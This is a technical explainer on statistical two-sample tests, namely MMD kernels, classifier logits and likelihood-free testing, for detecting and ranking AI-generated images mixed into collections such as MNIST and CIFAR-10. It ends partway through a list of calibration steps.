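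Sutherland and colleagues recommend maximising the whole expression inside Φ, including the threshold term, when the sample is small relative to the difference. For lightly contaminated sets, this advice probably applies at any sample size. If the tester collects images in proportion to 1/δ² to keep the power constant as δ shrinks, both terms inside Φ stay the same, so the threshold term never becomes negligible.

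The tester must choose the bandwidth on images not used in the test. Suppose someone tries 30 bandwidths on the same images and reports the smallest p-value. If the 30 tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 5% by chance 79% of the time. Neighbouring bandwidths give similar results, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. Sutherland and colleagues therefore choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest.

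Kübler and colleagues point out that this procedure wastes the training images, because it uses them to select a kernel and then discards them. Their test keeps the witness function built on the training images and averages it over the test images. Their test has the most power with a "precision-weighted" witness, which gives less weight to directions in which images vary a lot, on the same principle as dividing by the standard deviation.

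### Three kernels on a GAN's digits

Sutherland and colleagues also tried the criterion on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real data. This GAN's developers had called its MNIST digits indistinguishable from real ones, and the crowd workers they hired could tell the two apart only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

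The raw output was easy for a test to catch because of artefacts in individual pixels. To make the problem harder, the testers rounded every generated pixel to black or white, which hardly changed how the digits looked. They then compared three kernels, each on 100 different test samples with 1,000 shuffles per test:

| Kernel | Alarms at the 1% level | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| One bandwidth, median rule | 42% | exactly 1.000 in three tests |
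| One bandwidth, power criterion | 57% | up to 0.135 |
| One bandwidth per pixel, power criterion | 100% | 0.000 in 98 tests, 0.001 in two |

The median bandwidth was five times as wide as the one the criterion chose. Its three p-values of 1.000 are strange in their own right, since under p = q the actual labelling should score below all 1,000 shuffles only about once in a thousand tests. (With the actual labelling counted among the shuffles, as it should be, the values of 0.000 would be 0.001.)

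Tuning one bandwidth raised the power by only 15 points. The larger gain came from giving each pixel its own bandwidth:

k(x, y) = exp( −Σⱼ (xⱼ − yⱼ)² / 2σⱼ² ),

where j runs over the 784 pixels. A pixel with a very large σⱼ drops out of the comparison. Sutherland and colleagues tuned all these bandwidths with the criterion on 2,000 training samples.

Giving each pixel its own bandwidth can help when only a few pixels separate real from generated digits. Suppose one pair of images differs in 135 irrelevant pixels, and a second pair differs in the same 135 and in 9 informative ones. With a single bandwidth of 12, the similarities are 0.63 and 0.61, which are hard to tell apart. If the kernel ignores the irrelevant pixels and uses a bandwidth of 3 for the informative ones, the similarities are 1 and 0.61.

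The learned weights also indicate where in the image the generator went wrong. Here they were large along the outer parts of the image and along a vertical line down the centre. The witness function can help identify what is wrong in those places, which the weights cannot do. The generator slightly overproduced slanted strokes like a "/" and underproduced upright 1s. A digit classifier found matching proportions of all ten digits in the two sets, so the generator had not simply drawn too few 1s. Sutherland and colleagues thought a human observer would find such a subtle difference in proportions hard to detect. Individual slanted 1s looked good, so examining the digits one by one would not have revealed the fault.

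Per-pixel bandwidths work for MNIST because the digits are centred, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image. In a bird photograph the bird can be anywhere in the frame, so a weight on one pixel would mean little. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* uses a more flexible kernel, whose shape varies from place to place. It estimates the directions in which the data spread around each reference point from that point's neighbours, then makes the kernel wide in those directions and narrow across them. In a toy problem with points on two thin arcs a tiny gap apart, such kernels distinguished the samples much better than round ones. This method also relies on an assumption, that the data lie near a thin surface.

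These results are for small digits from early generators, so the power figures don't show how well a pixel kernel would detect photographs generated by a current model. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, expect that a pixel kernel would need huge numbers of natural images to detect a difference in what the images depict.

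### How the bandwidth changes the ranking

The bandwidth matters for identifying suspect images as well as for detecting that a set contains generated ones. Dorigo shows that an image's witness score is proportional to the expected change in the set's MMD² when that image replaces an ordinary member. A bandwidth that makes the test insensitive to some kind of difference therefore makes the ranking by witness score insensitive to it too.

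Take the black-and-white digits again, with the same three distances. Suppose the generator has got stuck on one picture, a common fault in GANs, so that near-copies of it make up 2% of the suspect set and none of the reference set. Slanted 1s make up 20% of the suspect set and 10% of the reference set. All other pairs of images are unrelated. Leaving out each image's similarity to itself, the witness scores are:

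| Image | Bandwidth 2 | Bandwidth 12 | Bandwidth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.0121 | 0.0076 | 0.00014 |
| Slanted 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0194 | 0.00040 |
| Any other digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At bandwidth 2, the near-copies come first in the list, and all of them are fake. At bandwidth 12, the value given by the median rule, the slanted 1s from the same suspect set come first, and 57% of them are fake if every other digit in the set is real.

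The power criterion favors kernels that make the test on the whole set reliable, so it does not settle which ranking to use. At bandwidth 12, slanted 1s account for over 90% of the MMD² because there are so many of them. A tester who wants to find the images most certain to be fake may prefer a narrower kernel than the one that gives the best test, although a narrow kernel's witness function is noisier when there are few images.

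At very wide bandwidths the ranking becomes crude. By the same expansion as before, the witness score of an image t is approximately t · (mean of q − mean of p)/σ², plus a constant, so the ranking orders images by how far they lie in the direction from the average reference image to the average suspect image. If the generated digits are slightly bolder on average, the boldest digits come first, and a genuine digit in thick ink can outrank every generated one.

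### Too many dimensions for the witness

Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, object that the kernel estimate of the witness function does not work well in high dimensions, the same problem that led Lloyd and Ghahramani to compress their digits.

If images had d independent, normally distributed features, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two images would be √(2/d) of its mean, which is 100% for 2 features and 5% for 784. With 784 features and the median bandwidth, most similarities would lie between 0.59 and 0.62, so no image would have distinctly close neighbours. The pixels of real digits depend on one another, so the effect is weaker for them, but still present.

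The remedy is to reduce the dimension first. Lloyd and Ghahramani used principal component analysis to project the data onto the two directions in which they vary most. They checked this on artificial ten-dimensional data with five clusters, one of which had heavier tails than the fitted model allowed. The test gave a borderline p-value of 0.05, but the witness function clearly identified the misfitted cluster. They repeated the reduction for every resampled dataset so that the calibration accounted for that step.

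Using only two components can also discard the evidence, because real and generated digits may differ in directions other than those in which digits vary most. The outer pixels that the GAN got wrong are probably an example, since real digits rarely have ink there and those pixels vary little. Seth and colleagues propose instead converting the data back into the model's hidden variables and testing those. That requires access to the generator, which an archive usually doesn't have.

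A third option is to use the power criterion to choose the reduction as well as the bandwidth. Sutherland and colleagues note that a kernel applied to any function of the images is still a kernel. A neural network can therefore turn each image into a short list of features, and training the network to increase the criterion gives a deep kernel. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) trains a deep kernel by maximising test power to separate real images from generated ones. Wei and colleagues extend the criterion to sets of unequal size, which helps a tester who has many more reference images than suspect ones.

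Wei and colleagues also construct a case in which the MMD is positive but σ₁ is zero, which earlier papers had assumed was impossible. This cannot happen with a Gaussian kernel and data spread over a region of space, and where it does happen the test should have excellent power anyway.

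## Five hundred digits, 40% of them generated: ranking the likely fakes

In the GAN experiment, every suspect digit was generated. An archive has to deal with a mixture, and Cheng and Cloninger built one from MNIST. Their reference set has 500 authentic digits, and their suspect set has 300 authentic digits and 200 generated ones, so δ = 0.4. They trained on half of each set and tested on the other half, which leaves 150 authentic and 100 generated digits in the held-out half of the suspect set.

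The generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Cheng and Cloninger trained it on 50,000 MNIST digits with a code of ten numbers. To make a fake, they encoded a real digit, added a little random noise to the ten numbers and decoded the result. Each fake is therefore an altered real digit, closer to a retouched photo than an invented one. The fakes presumably contain about the same share of each digit as the real images, so a test can't succeed just by detecting an excess of one digit.

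Two methods then had to detect the mixture and rank the held-out suspect digits. One used a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, with a bandwidth tuned on the training half. The other used a small convolutional network with 5 × 5 filters, trained to tell the reference set from the suspect set.

### Accuracy as a test statistic

The simplest way to turn a classifier into a two-sample test is to check whether it beats guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train the classifier to predict which set an image comes from and use its accuracy on held-out images as the test statistic.

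If p = q, the labels carry no information and the classifier is right half the time on unseen images. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. With n = 500 held-out digits, the accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points around 50%, so a 5% test raises an alarm above about 53.7%. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive that

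power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ).

For 500 digits, an accuracy of 55.6% is enough for 80% power.

These accuracies would be poor for an ordinary classifier, but most of the images labelled "suspect" here are real. Even a classifier that separated authentic from generated digits perfectly would label the 100 generated digits "suspect" and all the authentic ones "reference", which is wrong for the 150 authentic digits in the suspect half. Its accuracy would be (250 + 100)/500, or 70%. In general, no classifier can exceed (1 + δ)/2 on average, which is 52.5% when δ = 0.05.

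That is below the 53.7% threshold, so at δ = 0.05 the binomial version of the test would usually miss the fakes even with a perfect classifier. A permutation test does much better. If the perfect classifier flags 12 of the 500 held-out images and all 12 are in the suspect half, a random shuffle would put them all there only about once in 4,700 tries, so the test clearly rejects the null hypothesis. The binomial formula treats each answer as a separate coin toss, but when the two halves are of equal size, the accuracy of a classifier that flags only a few images can't be far from 50% by chance.

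The accuracy test has worked well on some real data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used it to tell apart machine-learning papers on different topics, with test samples of 138 to 394 articles. At the 1% level, its power was 100% for all five pairs of topics, while the power of an MMD test ranged from 88% to 100%. But each sample contained papers on only one topic, and telling neuroscience papers from learning theory papers is much easier than finding a few fakes.

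### Keeping the whole logit

The logit test of Cheng and Cloninger differs only in its statistic, which is the average logit over the held-out suspect images minus the average over the held-out reference images. It still uses permutation for calibration.

The accuracy test keeps only the sign of each logit, which greatly reduced its power in the bell-curve experiment. Ranking has a more basic problem, because the sign only sorts the images into two groups, "suspect" and "reference", with no order within either. An image slightly more common among fakes than among real images goes in the same group as an image only the generator could have made.

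The sign also depends on how many reference and suspect images the tester collected. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that a trained classifier's odds that an image belongs to the suspect set estimate the likelihood ratio q/p multiplied by a known constant, the number of suspect training images divided by the number of reference ones. With 10,000 reference images, 1,000 suspect ones and δ = 0.4, the ideal classifier labels an image suspect only if that kind of image is at least 23.5 times as common among fakes as among real photographs. The constant adds the same number to every logit, so it changes neither the ranking nor the difference between the averages.

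### Why the logit puts fakes in the right order

For sets of equal size, the ideal logit is log(q/p), and substituting the mixture q = (1 − δ)p + δg gives

ideal logit = log(q/p) = log(1 − δ + δ × g/p).

In this formula, only g/p varies from image to image. This is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often the generator produces that kind of image than a camera does. The logit rises with g/p, so it ranks images by this ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking catches more fakes for the same number of real images wrongly flagged. The ranking is the same for every δ above zero.

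The same algebra gives the chance that a suspect image is fake, which is δg/q, or 1 − (1 − δ)/e^logit. Here are the values for a large and a small fake fraction:

| g/p | Ideal logit, δ = 0.4 | Chance of being fake, δ = 0.4 | Ideal logit, δ = 0.01 | Chance of being fake, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | 0% | −0.010 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 67% | 0.020 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.53 | 87% | 0.086 | 9% |
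| 100 | 3.70 | 99% | 0.69 | 50% |

Particle physicists rely on this result to train classifiers without labels. At the Large Hadron Collider, some sprays of particles start from a quark and others from a gluon, and nobody can label the individual sprays in real data. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, prove a more general version in which both sets are mixtures, with fractions f₁ and f₂ of the class of interest. If L is the likelihood ratio between the pure classes, the ratio between the mixtures is

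(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂),

which rises with L as long as f₁ > f₂. An archive's trusted photographs could therefore include some fakes without changing the ideal ranking, provided that the suspect set has a larger share of them.

Metodiev and colleagues stress that the result holds only with unlimited data. They tested it on two overlapping bell curves, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training examples per set. Training on mixtures matched training on labelled data only when the sets were large enough and the two fractions were far enough apart.

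The table suggests why a small δ is so much harder. Take a kind of image with g/p = 10, and suppose the tester estimates its logit by counting how many images of that kind each set contains. For the estimate to stand two standard errors above zero at δ = 0.4, it takes about 2 such images in the reference set and 10 in the suspect set. At δ = 0.01 it takes about 1,000 in each. (A neural network can pool evidence across similar kinds of image, so it may need fewer.)

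A tester can also use the formula to estimate δ. Where the generator produces nothing, g/p is 0 and the logit is log(1 − δ), the lowest value an ideal logit can take. In the digit experiment this minimum is −0.51. If a large group of images had logits near −0.51 and none had lower ones, the tester would estimate δ as 1 − e^(−0.51), or 0.4. But if the generator makes at least a few images of every kind, the lowest logit is higher than log(1 − δ) and the estimate is too low. The method also needs accurate logits, and a network trained for 100 passes over 500 digits is probably overconfident.

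Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry*, extend this idea to several sets and several hidden classes. For example, an archive might want to separate real photographs from the output of two different generators, using uploads from several contributors. The classifier learns to predict which set each image came from. Its ideal predictions, plotted as points, fall inside a triangle (or its equivalent in more dimensions) with one corner for each hidden class, and the corners' positions determine the proportions in every set. The method needs at least as many sets as classes, sufficiently different proportions across the sets, and some images in each class that no other class contains. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it recovered classes and proportions from set membership alone. But those classes were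 types of digit and object, which overlap far less than real photographs and good fakes do.

### A kernel witness gives a different order

The kernel witness instead measures a smoothed q − p, so it can rank a common kind of image above a rarer kind that is far more likely to be fake. To see how this affects a tester who checks suspects in ranked order, suppose 100 of 250 held-out digits are fake. The generator makes two kinds of digit too often, and for simplicity g/p is the same for all the other kinds. The kernel gives similarity 1 to two digits of the same kind and 0 to digits of different kinds.

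| Kind of digit | Share of real digits | Share of generated digits | Expected among 250 suspects | Witness | Ideal logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | 45 real, 55 fake | 0.100 | 0.29 |
| B | 2% | 20% | 3 real, 20 fake | 0.072 | 1.53 |
| All others | 68% | 25% | 102 real, 25 fake | below 0 | −0.29 |

Ranking by the witness puts every digit of kind A above every digit of kind B, so about 11 of the first 20 digits are fake. Ranking by logit puts kind B first, and about 17 of the first 20 are fake. Kind B also contributes 58% of the logit statistic, compared with 15% for kind A, while kind A contributes about twice as much as kind B to the MMD².

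Blurring causes a second kind of error. Suppose 2% of real digits belong to a kind C that the generator never makes, and that these digits look enough like kind A to have similarity 0.5 to it. Their witness value is 0.5 × 0.100 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.042. Because this is positive, all these real digits appear on the list ahead of most of the suspect set, even though their ideal logit is −0.51, the lowest possible.

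### Sixty against ninety

Cheng and Cloninger sorted the 250 held-out suspect digits by each method's score. The first 100 included about 60 fakes for the tuned kernel and about 90 for the logit, compared with an average of 40 if 100 digits were picked at random. Of the first 48 digits on each list, which they displayed, the kernel's included 5 authentic digits and the logit's included none.

| Part of the list | Kernel witness | Classifier logit |
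|---|---|---|
| First 48 digits | 43 fakes | 48 fakes |
| Next 52 digits | about 17 fakes | about 42 fakes |
| All 100 | about 60 fakes | about 90 fakes |

The middle row is the most informative. After the kernel has listed its first 48 digits, 202 remain, and 57 of those are fake. A random choice of 52 from this remainder would contain about 15 fakes, and the kernel found about 17. So the kernel identified some 40 fakes with high precision and then did little better than guessing. The logit's precision after its first 48 digits was still about 80%. A tester who looked only at the top of the list would see a small difference in precision (90% for the kernel against 100% for the logit) and would badly overestimate the kernel's precision further down.

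Both methods flagged the set as a whole. In a histogram of 1,000 shuffles, the logit statistic was further from its shuffled values than the MMD was from its own.

The difference between q − p and q/p probably explains only part of why the kernel did so much worse. The kernel compares whole images pixel by pixel, so most of the distance between two digits reflects which digits they are, how they slant and how thick their strokes are. The fakes are rebuilt copies of real digits, so they vary in much the same ways. A convolutional network can look for a local flaw, such as a slightly blurred edge, anywhere in the image.

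The kernel could also have been tuned better. Cheng and Cloninger tried eight bandwidths from 0.5 to 64 and chose the one with the largest MMD² on the training half, a rule that Sutherland and colleagues had found unreliable on their Blobs data. Cheng and Cloninger acknowledge that a power-based criterion may be better and say they used the MMD for simplicity. The figure of 60 therefore comes from one modestly tuned pixel kernel, and a deep kernel could do much better.

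### Power, sample size and a better generator

The ranking comes from a single run, but Cheng and Cloninger measured power more thoroughly, with 400 test runs for each of 20 rounds of training. They varied δ and the total number of images across both sets, up to 500. The logit test had the most power in every setting. From 300 images upward, both classifier tests had much more power than both kernel tests, even though tuning the bandwidth improved the kernel test over the median rule.

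With 300 images and δ of 0.4 or more, the classifier tests had power close to 1. Half of each 150-image set goes to training, so at δ = 0.4 the network trains on only 75 reference digits and 75 suspect digits, about 30 of which are fake. Training was also more stable than in the bell-curve experiment.

Cheng and Cloninger then made the fakes harder to detect. They removed the ten-number bottleneck from the autoencoder, which left a code of 128 numbers, and added less noise to each number. The new fakes lie closer to authentic digits in pixel distance. With up to 500 images, both kernel tests raised alarms on them hardly more often than they would on a set with no fakes. The logit test was still the most powerful, and the accuracy test was comparable to it from 300 images upward.

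The kernel tests' failure makes sense here because a Gaussian kernel on pixels depends only on pixel distance, and this generator moves each digit only a short distance in pixel space. The classifier's success is harder to interpret because it may have learned to recognise badly drawn digits or the texture that the decoder leaves behind.

There is some reason to suspect texture. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran two-sample tests on GAN-generated bedrooms and faces, and every test that worked directly on pixels separated real from fake almost perfectly, however good the images looked. The cause was a faint checkerboard pattern in the generated images. Such patterns can arise when a network enlarges an image with transposed convolutions, which the digit decoder also uses. They then ran the tests on features from a network trained to recognise objects in natural photographs, and the scores differed between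 good and bad GANs. Among the faces and bedrooms they displayed, those their classifier classified as fake with high confidence looked worse than those it could not classify confidently.

An archive could use either kind of evidence, since a generator's fingerprint is still a sign that the image is generated. But resizing or compressing the image might remove the fingerprint, and a different generator would leave a different one.

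Cheng and Cloninger also give a theoretical argument for why networks can handle images. They prove that the power of the logit test approaches 1 as the test sample grows, assuming the network is large enough and training finds the best possible fit. The required network size generally grows like ε^(−D/2), where ε is the allowed error and D is the number of pixels, but like ε^(−d/2) if the images lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, that means 10³⁹² parameters for 784 pixels and 10⁵ for a ten-dimensional surface.

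A simulated example shows the same advantage when the two distributions are thin arcs on a sphere, one rotated slightly from the other. The median-bandwidth kernel test had trivial power on the test half, and only about 20% power when it used all the data at the largest sample size. The logit test's power rose fastest as the rotation increased. It even beat a kernel test whose bandwidth was chosen after seeing which one gave the most power, most clearly with more than 200 images.

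### How much the ranking proves

Luck can't explain either result. If a method picked 100 of the 250 digits at random, the number of fakes would have a standard deviation of about 4 around 40, so even the kernel's 60 is about five standard deviations above chance. We can't tell from one run how much the figures would change with another sample or another round of training. It could be quite a bit, given how much the networks' results varied on the bell curve.

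A bigger concern is that 40% is a very large fake fraction. At the cut after 100 digits, the logit's list includes 90% of the fakes and 10 of the 150 authentic digits, or 6.7%. If those two rates held for a suspect set of 1,000 images with δ = 0.05, the list would contain 45 fakes and about 63 authentic images, a precision of 42%. The rates would actually be worse, because a training half of 250 suspect images would contain only 12 or 13 fakes.

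MNIST is also among the easiest image datasets. Its digits are small, centred and grey on a plain background, so the authentic ones vary little compared with photographs, and a small network can learn from 500 digits. Photographs of birds can differ in lighting, background, camera and species, and the network must learn to ignore these differences from the same kind of weak labels.

The network's success with weak labels is the most surprising part of the result, and probably the most solid. In the training half, 150 of the 250 digits labelled "suspect" were authentic, and nothing in the labels showed which. As Metodiev and colleagues note, this is equivalent to training on real-versus-fake labels with many of the real images randomly mislabelled. Yet the first 48 digits on the ranked list were all fake. The mislabelled digits look just like the reference digits, so on average they pull the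 logits of ordinary digits towards a common value and leave those of the fakes above it.

Deciding which images to remove requires a cut-off in the ranking, and the two sets alone are not enough to choose one. Metodiev and colleagues suggest calibrating on smaller samples whose class proportions are known. The share of held-out reference images above the cut-off gives the rate at which real images are wrongly flagged. Finding the share of fakes caught also requires knowing δ.

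### Training a witness for power

Kübler and colleagues object that training a classifier optimizes for accurate probabilities and improves the test's power only as a by-product. Their witness two-sample test instead uses the training half to find the function h with the largest signal-to-spread ratio, which determines the power of a test with a fixed score. It then uses the test half as the logit test does.

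If h could be any function and the sets were equally large, setting the derivative of this ratio to zero would give (q − p)/(q + p). This equals 2s − 1, where s = q/(p + q) is the ideal classifier's probability that an image is a suspect. It rises with q/p, so it ranks images in the same order as the ideal logit. With unlimited data, training for power and training a classifier therefore give the same ranking, while the ordinary kernel witness gives a different one.

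Kübler and colleagues mostly use functions built from a kernel, for which there is an exact solution. The witness is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, h(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(zᵢ, t). An ordinary kernel witness gives every suspect image the same positive weight and every reference image the same negative one. Call that list of weights d. The learned weights are

α = (KNK/n + λK)⁻¹ K d,

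where K is the table of similarities between the n training images. N is a matrix that subtracts each set's own average and adjusts for the sizes of the sets, so KNK/n captures how much the similarities vary within a set. The number λ limits how far the weights can move to reduce that variation. When λ is very large, the formula gives back the ordinary witness and its density-difference ordering. As λ shrinks, the witness moves towards (q − p)/(q + p), but it also fits the noise in the training half more closely. The tester picks λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values on different parts of the training half.

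In their experiments, the benefit depended on how much the tester knew beforehand. They used a version of Blobs with nine stretched clusters and 100 points from each distribution. When they fixed a kernel in advance, tests that used all the data without splitting had more power than the witness tests. When the tester had to choose among ten bandwidths, witnesses learned on the training part did better, for most ways of splitting the data, than the usual approach of tuning a kernel and re-estimating its witness on the test part. Choosing a bandwidth worked best with more than half the data in the training part, but they could not determine how much more and recommend an even split.

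They then took a published deep kernel, left its network and settings unchanged, and built the witness from the training data. This raised the power on a harder version of Blobs and on simulated particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons. The kernel-based witness with learned weights also had high power on both, compared with accuracy-based and logit-based tests.

These experiments measured only power, on points with two measurements each and collisions with four. They don't show whether a learned witness would bring the kernel's 60 fakes closer to the logit's 90. The theory suggests it might, since a smaller λ corrects the order, but a smaller λ can't make pixel distance sensitive to a blurred edge. The kernel would have to work on learned features to detect that.

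Training on half the data also leaves half the suspect set without a score. The digit experiment used 250 suspect images for training, including 100 fakes that were therefore never ranked. A tester can score these images by swapping the halves and training again. The two networks may produce logits on different scales, so it is safer to rank each half separately than to merge the raw scores.

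## Diffusion images planted in CIFAR-10: testing with known fakes in hand

A tester who already has examples of fakes can train on those and keep every suspect image for the test, instead of using half the suspect set for training, as Cheng and Cloninger did with the digits. Gerber and colleagues worked out the theory of this case, then tried the approach on colour photographs mixed with images from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains.

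The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks. Gerber and colleagues generated 10,000 fakes with a public version of DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) that makes pictures in the style of CIFAR-10.

### Two labelled sets and a batch

The tester has n real photographs, n images from a contaminated source of the kind the tester worries about (the "alternative"), and a suspect set of m unlabelled images. The task is to decide which of the two labelled sets the suspect set resembles.

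With p for real photographs and g for the generator, as before, the alternative is

a = (2/3)p + (1/3)g.

The batch is either all real or about one-third generated. Gerber and colleagues chose a mixture because an entirely generated batch can be too easy to tell from a real one.

Each image is labelled only by the set it belongs to. In the main comparison, each labelled set has 1,920 images. The alternative set contains about 640 fakes and 1,280 ordinary photographs, with no labels to tell them apart. Even the best possible classifier would sort only two in three images into the right set. An archive would be in this position if it had an old, unsorted collection of uploads that it knew to be about one-third generated. Someone who can run the generator could label pure fakes instead, which the theory suggests is much better.

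### The position of the batch on a line

The witness now compares an image t with the two labelled sets:

w(t) = average similarity of t to the alternative set − average similarity of t to the real set.

The test statistic T is the average of w(t) over the batch. No batch image belongs to either labelled set, so no image can raise its own score through its similarity to itself, which was a problem in the two-set version.

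A kernel assigns every distribution a point in a space with very many dimensions, and the MMD is the distance between two such points. A mixture of two distributions lies on the line between their points, so if a share ν of the batch comes from the alternative and the rest is real, the batch's point lies a fraction ν of the way from the real point to the alternative point. Sampling noise also moves it off the line in every other direction. The statistic T measures only how far the batch has moved along the line.

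The threshold is a position on the same line:

γ = average of w over the labelled real images + π × MMD²(real, alternative).

The average leaves out each real image's similarity to itself. The second term is the gap between the average scores of the two labelled sets, so the alarm goes off when a batch's score has covered a fraction π of that gap. To detect any batch with at least a share δ of the alternative, the tester sets π = δ/2, halfway between a clean batch and one with share δ.

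Suppose the labelled alternative contains only fakes, and the witness averages −0.20 over real images and +0.20 over fakes. A batch with 10% fakes then averages −0.16, and the threshold is −0.18. If individual image scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 images has a standard error of 0.03, and the false positive and false negative rates are each about 25%. With 1,000 images, both rates fall below 2%.

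Because the test ignores sideways movement, it can tolerate some harmless differences that an ordinary two-sample test would detect. If the batch's real photographs come from a different season than the reference photographs, the batch moves, but not necessarily along the line. Gerber and colleagues allow the batch to sit off the line by up to R times the distance between the two labelled points, and they prove that the test still works if one of its sample-size requirements grows by a factor of (1 + R)². The test can't tolerate a harmless difference that resembles the difference between real and fake. If the generator tends to blur its pictures, real photographs taken through a cheap lens will also move along the line.

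### Why not measure the distance from the real set?

It may seem more natural to compute the MMD between the batch and the real set and raise an alarm if it is large. Write BB for the average similarity within the batch, RR and AA for those within the real and alternative sets, and BR and BA for those between the batch and each labelled set. Then

MMD²(batch, real) = BB + RR − 2BR,

MMD²(batch, alternative) = BB + AA − 2BA.

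When the batch is small, BB is an average over few pairs and is very noisy. Subtracting the second line from the first removes BB and leaves 2(BA − BR) + RR − AA. Since BA − BR is T, asking which labelled set the batch is closer to is the same as comparing T with a fixed number, which is γ at π = ½.

A toy problem from the same paper shows how much this matters. There are 100 kinds of item. Each odd-numbered kind makes up 1.3% of the real distribution and 0.7% of the alternative, and the even-numbered kinds have the reverse shares. Two items have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, so MMD² = 100 × 0.006² = 0.0036.

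With a batch of 36 items and labelled sets of unlimited size, the expected value of the projection T differs by 0.0036 between a real batch and an alternative one. Its standard deviation is about 0.00095, so the two cases are 3.8 standard deviations apart. The expected distance from the real set also differs by 0.0036, but its standard deviation is about 0.0041, so the separation is only 0.9 standard deviations. Reaching a separation of 2.5 standard deviations takes about 16 items with the projection and about 100 with the distance.

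Both tests need more items when a smaller fraction δ of the batch comes from the alternative. At δ = 10%, the projection needs about 1,600 items and the distance about 10,000. Both numbers grow like 1/δ², so the ratio between them stays the same as δ shrinks.

### How many images of each kind

The main theorem of Gerber and colleagues gives sample sizes that are enough for the test with threshold γ to succeed. For a batch that lies on the line (R = 0), the requirements are

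min(m, n) ≥ c × C λ_max log(1/α) / (εδ)²

min(n, √(nm)) ≥ c × C ‖λ‖ log(1/α) / (δε²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the batch size, and n is the size of each labelled set.
- ε is the MMD between the real and alternative distributions, so it is small if the fakes are good.
- δ is the smallest share of the alternative that the test has to detect.
- α is the total error, the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate.
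- λ_max and ‖λ‖ describe the kernel. One can write any such kernel as a weighted sum of products of basic patterns. λ_max is the largest weight, and ‖λ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it is large if the kernel responds to many different patterns at once.
- C is an upper limit on how concentrated the distributions are, and c is an unspecified constant.

Both inequalities follow from requiring the signal in T, which is δε², to exceed the noise. If the tester knew the witness exactly, the only noise would come from averaging over m images and would be at most about ε√(Cλ_max/m), which gives m ≥ Cλ_max/(εδ)². But the tester estimates the witness from n labelled images, which adds noise of about C‖λ‖/√(nm) and gives the condition on √(nm).

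The second condition is what allows the tester to trade one kind of image for the other. In the toy problem λ_max is 1, ‖λ‖ is 10 and C is 0.013. Setting c and the logarithm to 1, the theorem asks for these sizes:

| Batch size m | Labelled images per set, n |
|---|---|
| 4 | 326 |
| 12 | 109 |
| 36 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 36 |

Only the shape of the trade-off is meaningful, because the true constant is unknown. Starting from a batch of 36, the tester can make the batch nine times smaller by labelling nine times as many images, but increasing it to 1,000 saves no labelled images. Gerber and colleagues call this an asymmetric trade-off, and their simulations of the toy problem, with 10,000 runs, show the same shape.

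The asymmetry suits an archive because a contributor under suspicion has uploaded a fixed number of pictures, while real photographs are plentiful and labelled fakes are easy to make if the generator is public. *Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing and Applications of the Energy Distance*, Gerber's (2024) doctoral thesis, describes the trade-off between batch size and labelled data. In the worst case, a tester with the smallest workable batch needs enough labelled data to learn both distributions in detail. With a larger batch, the test can succeed on labelled sets far too small to learn either one.

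Under the theorem's bounds, labelling a mixture also takes more images than labelling pure fakes. Let ε be the distance from real images to pure fakes. A set that is one-third fake is a third of that distance from real images, and the square of its distance is a ninth of ε². Suppose one tester has labelled pure fakes and wants to detect δ = 1/3, while another has a labelled alternative that is one-third fake. The first requirement is the same for both, but the right-hand side of the second is three times as large for the mixture. For a given small batch, the tester with the mixture therefore needs nine times as many labelled images. If the fraction were 5%, the factor would be 400. These sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the true factor might be smaller, but it seems clear that an archive with access to the generator should label pure fakes.

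The main gap in the theory is how n should depend on δ. Gerber and colleagues also prove a lower bound, meaning sizes below which no test can work. At δ = 1 the two bounds nearly match, at least for small ε. For small δ they differ, because the upper bound requires a labelled set that grows at least as fast as 1/δ and the lower bound doesn't. At δ = 0.05 they differ by at least a factor of 20. The size actually needed is probably nearer the lower bound, at least for large batches, since Gerber and colleagues point out that a labelled set big enough to learn both distributions well would work for any δ if the batch is large enough.

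A test needs more images as fakes become rarer or more realistic. For smooth distributions in d dimensions, the number needed grows like 1/δ² as the fraction δ of fakes shrinks. As the difference ε between fakes and real images shrinks, the number grows like a power of 1/ε, and that power increases with d. Gerber and colleagues suggest this is why such methods work in particle physics, where the new particle is rare but looks quite different from the background. Labelled fakes help less when generated images hardly differ from photographs.

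### Training the kernel and calibrating on real images

The theorem covers a kernel fixed in advance. For photographs a fixed kernel on pixels does badly, so Gerber and colleagues train one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a neural network on the labelled sets so that the resulting kernel maximises the power criterion, the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation.
2. Draw m real images from a held-out pool, compute their average witness score, and repeat this 1,000 times. These values show what clean batches look like.
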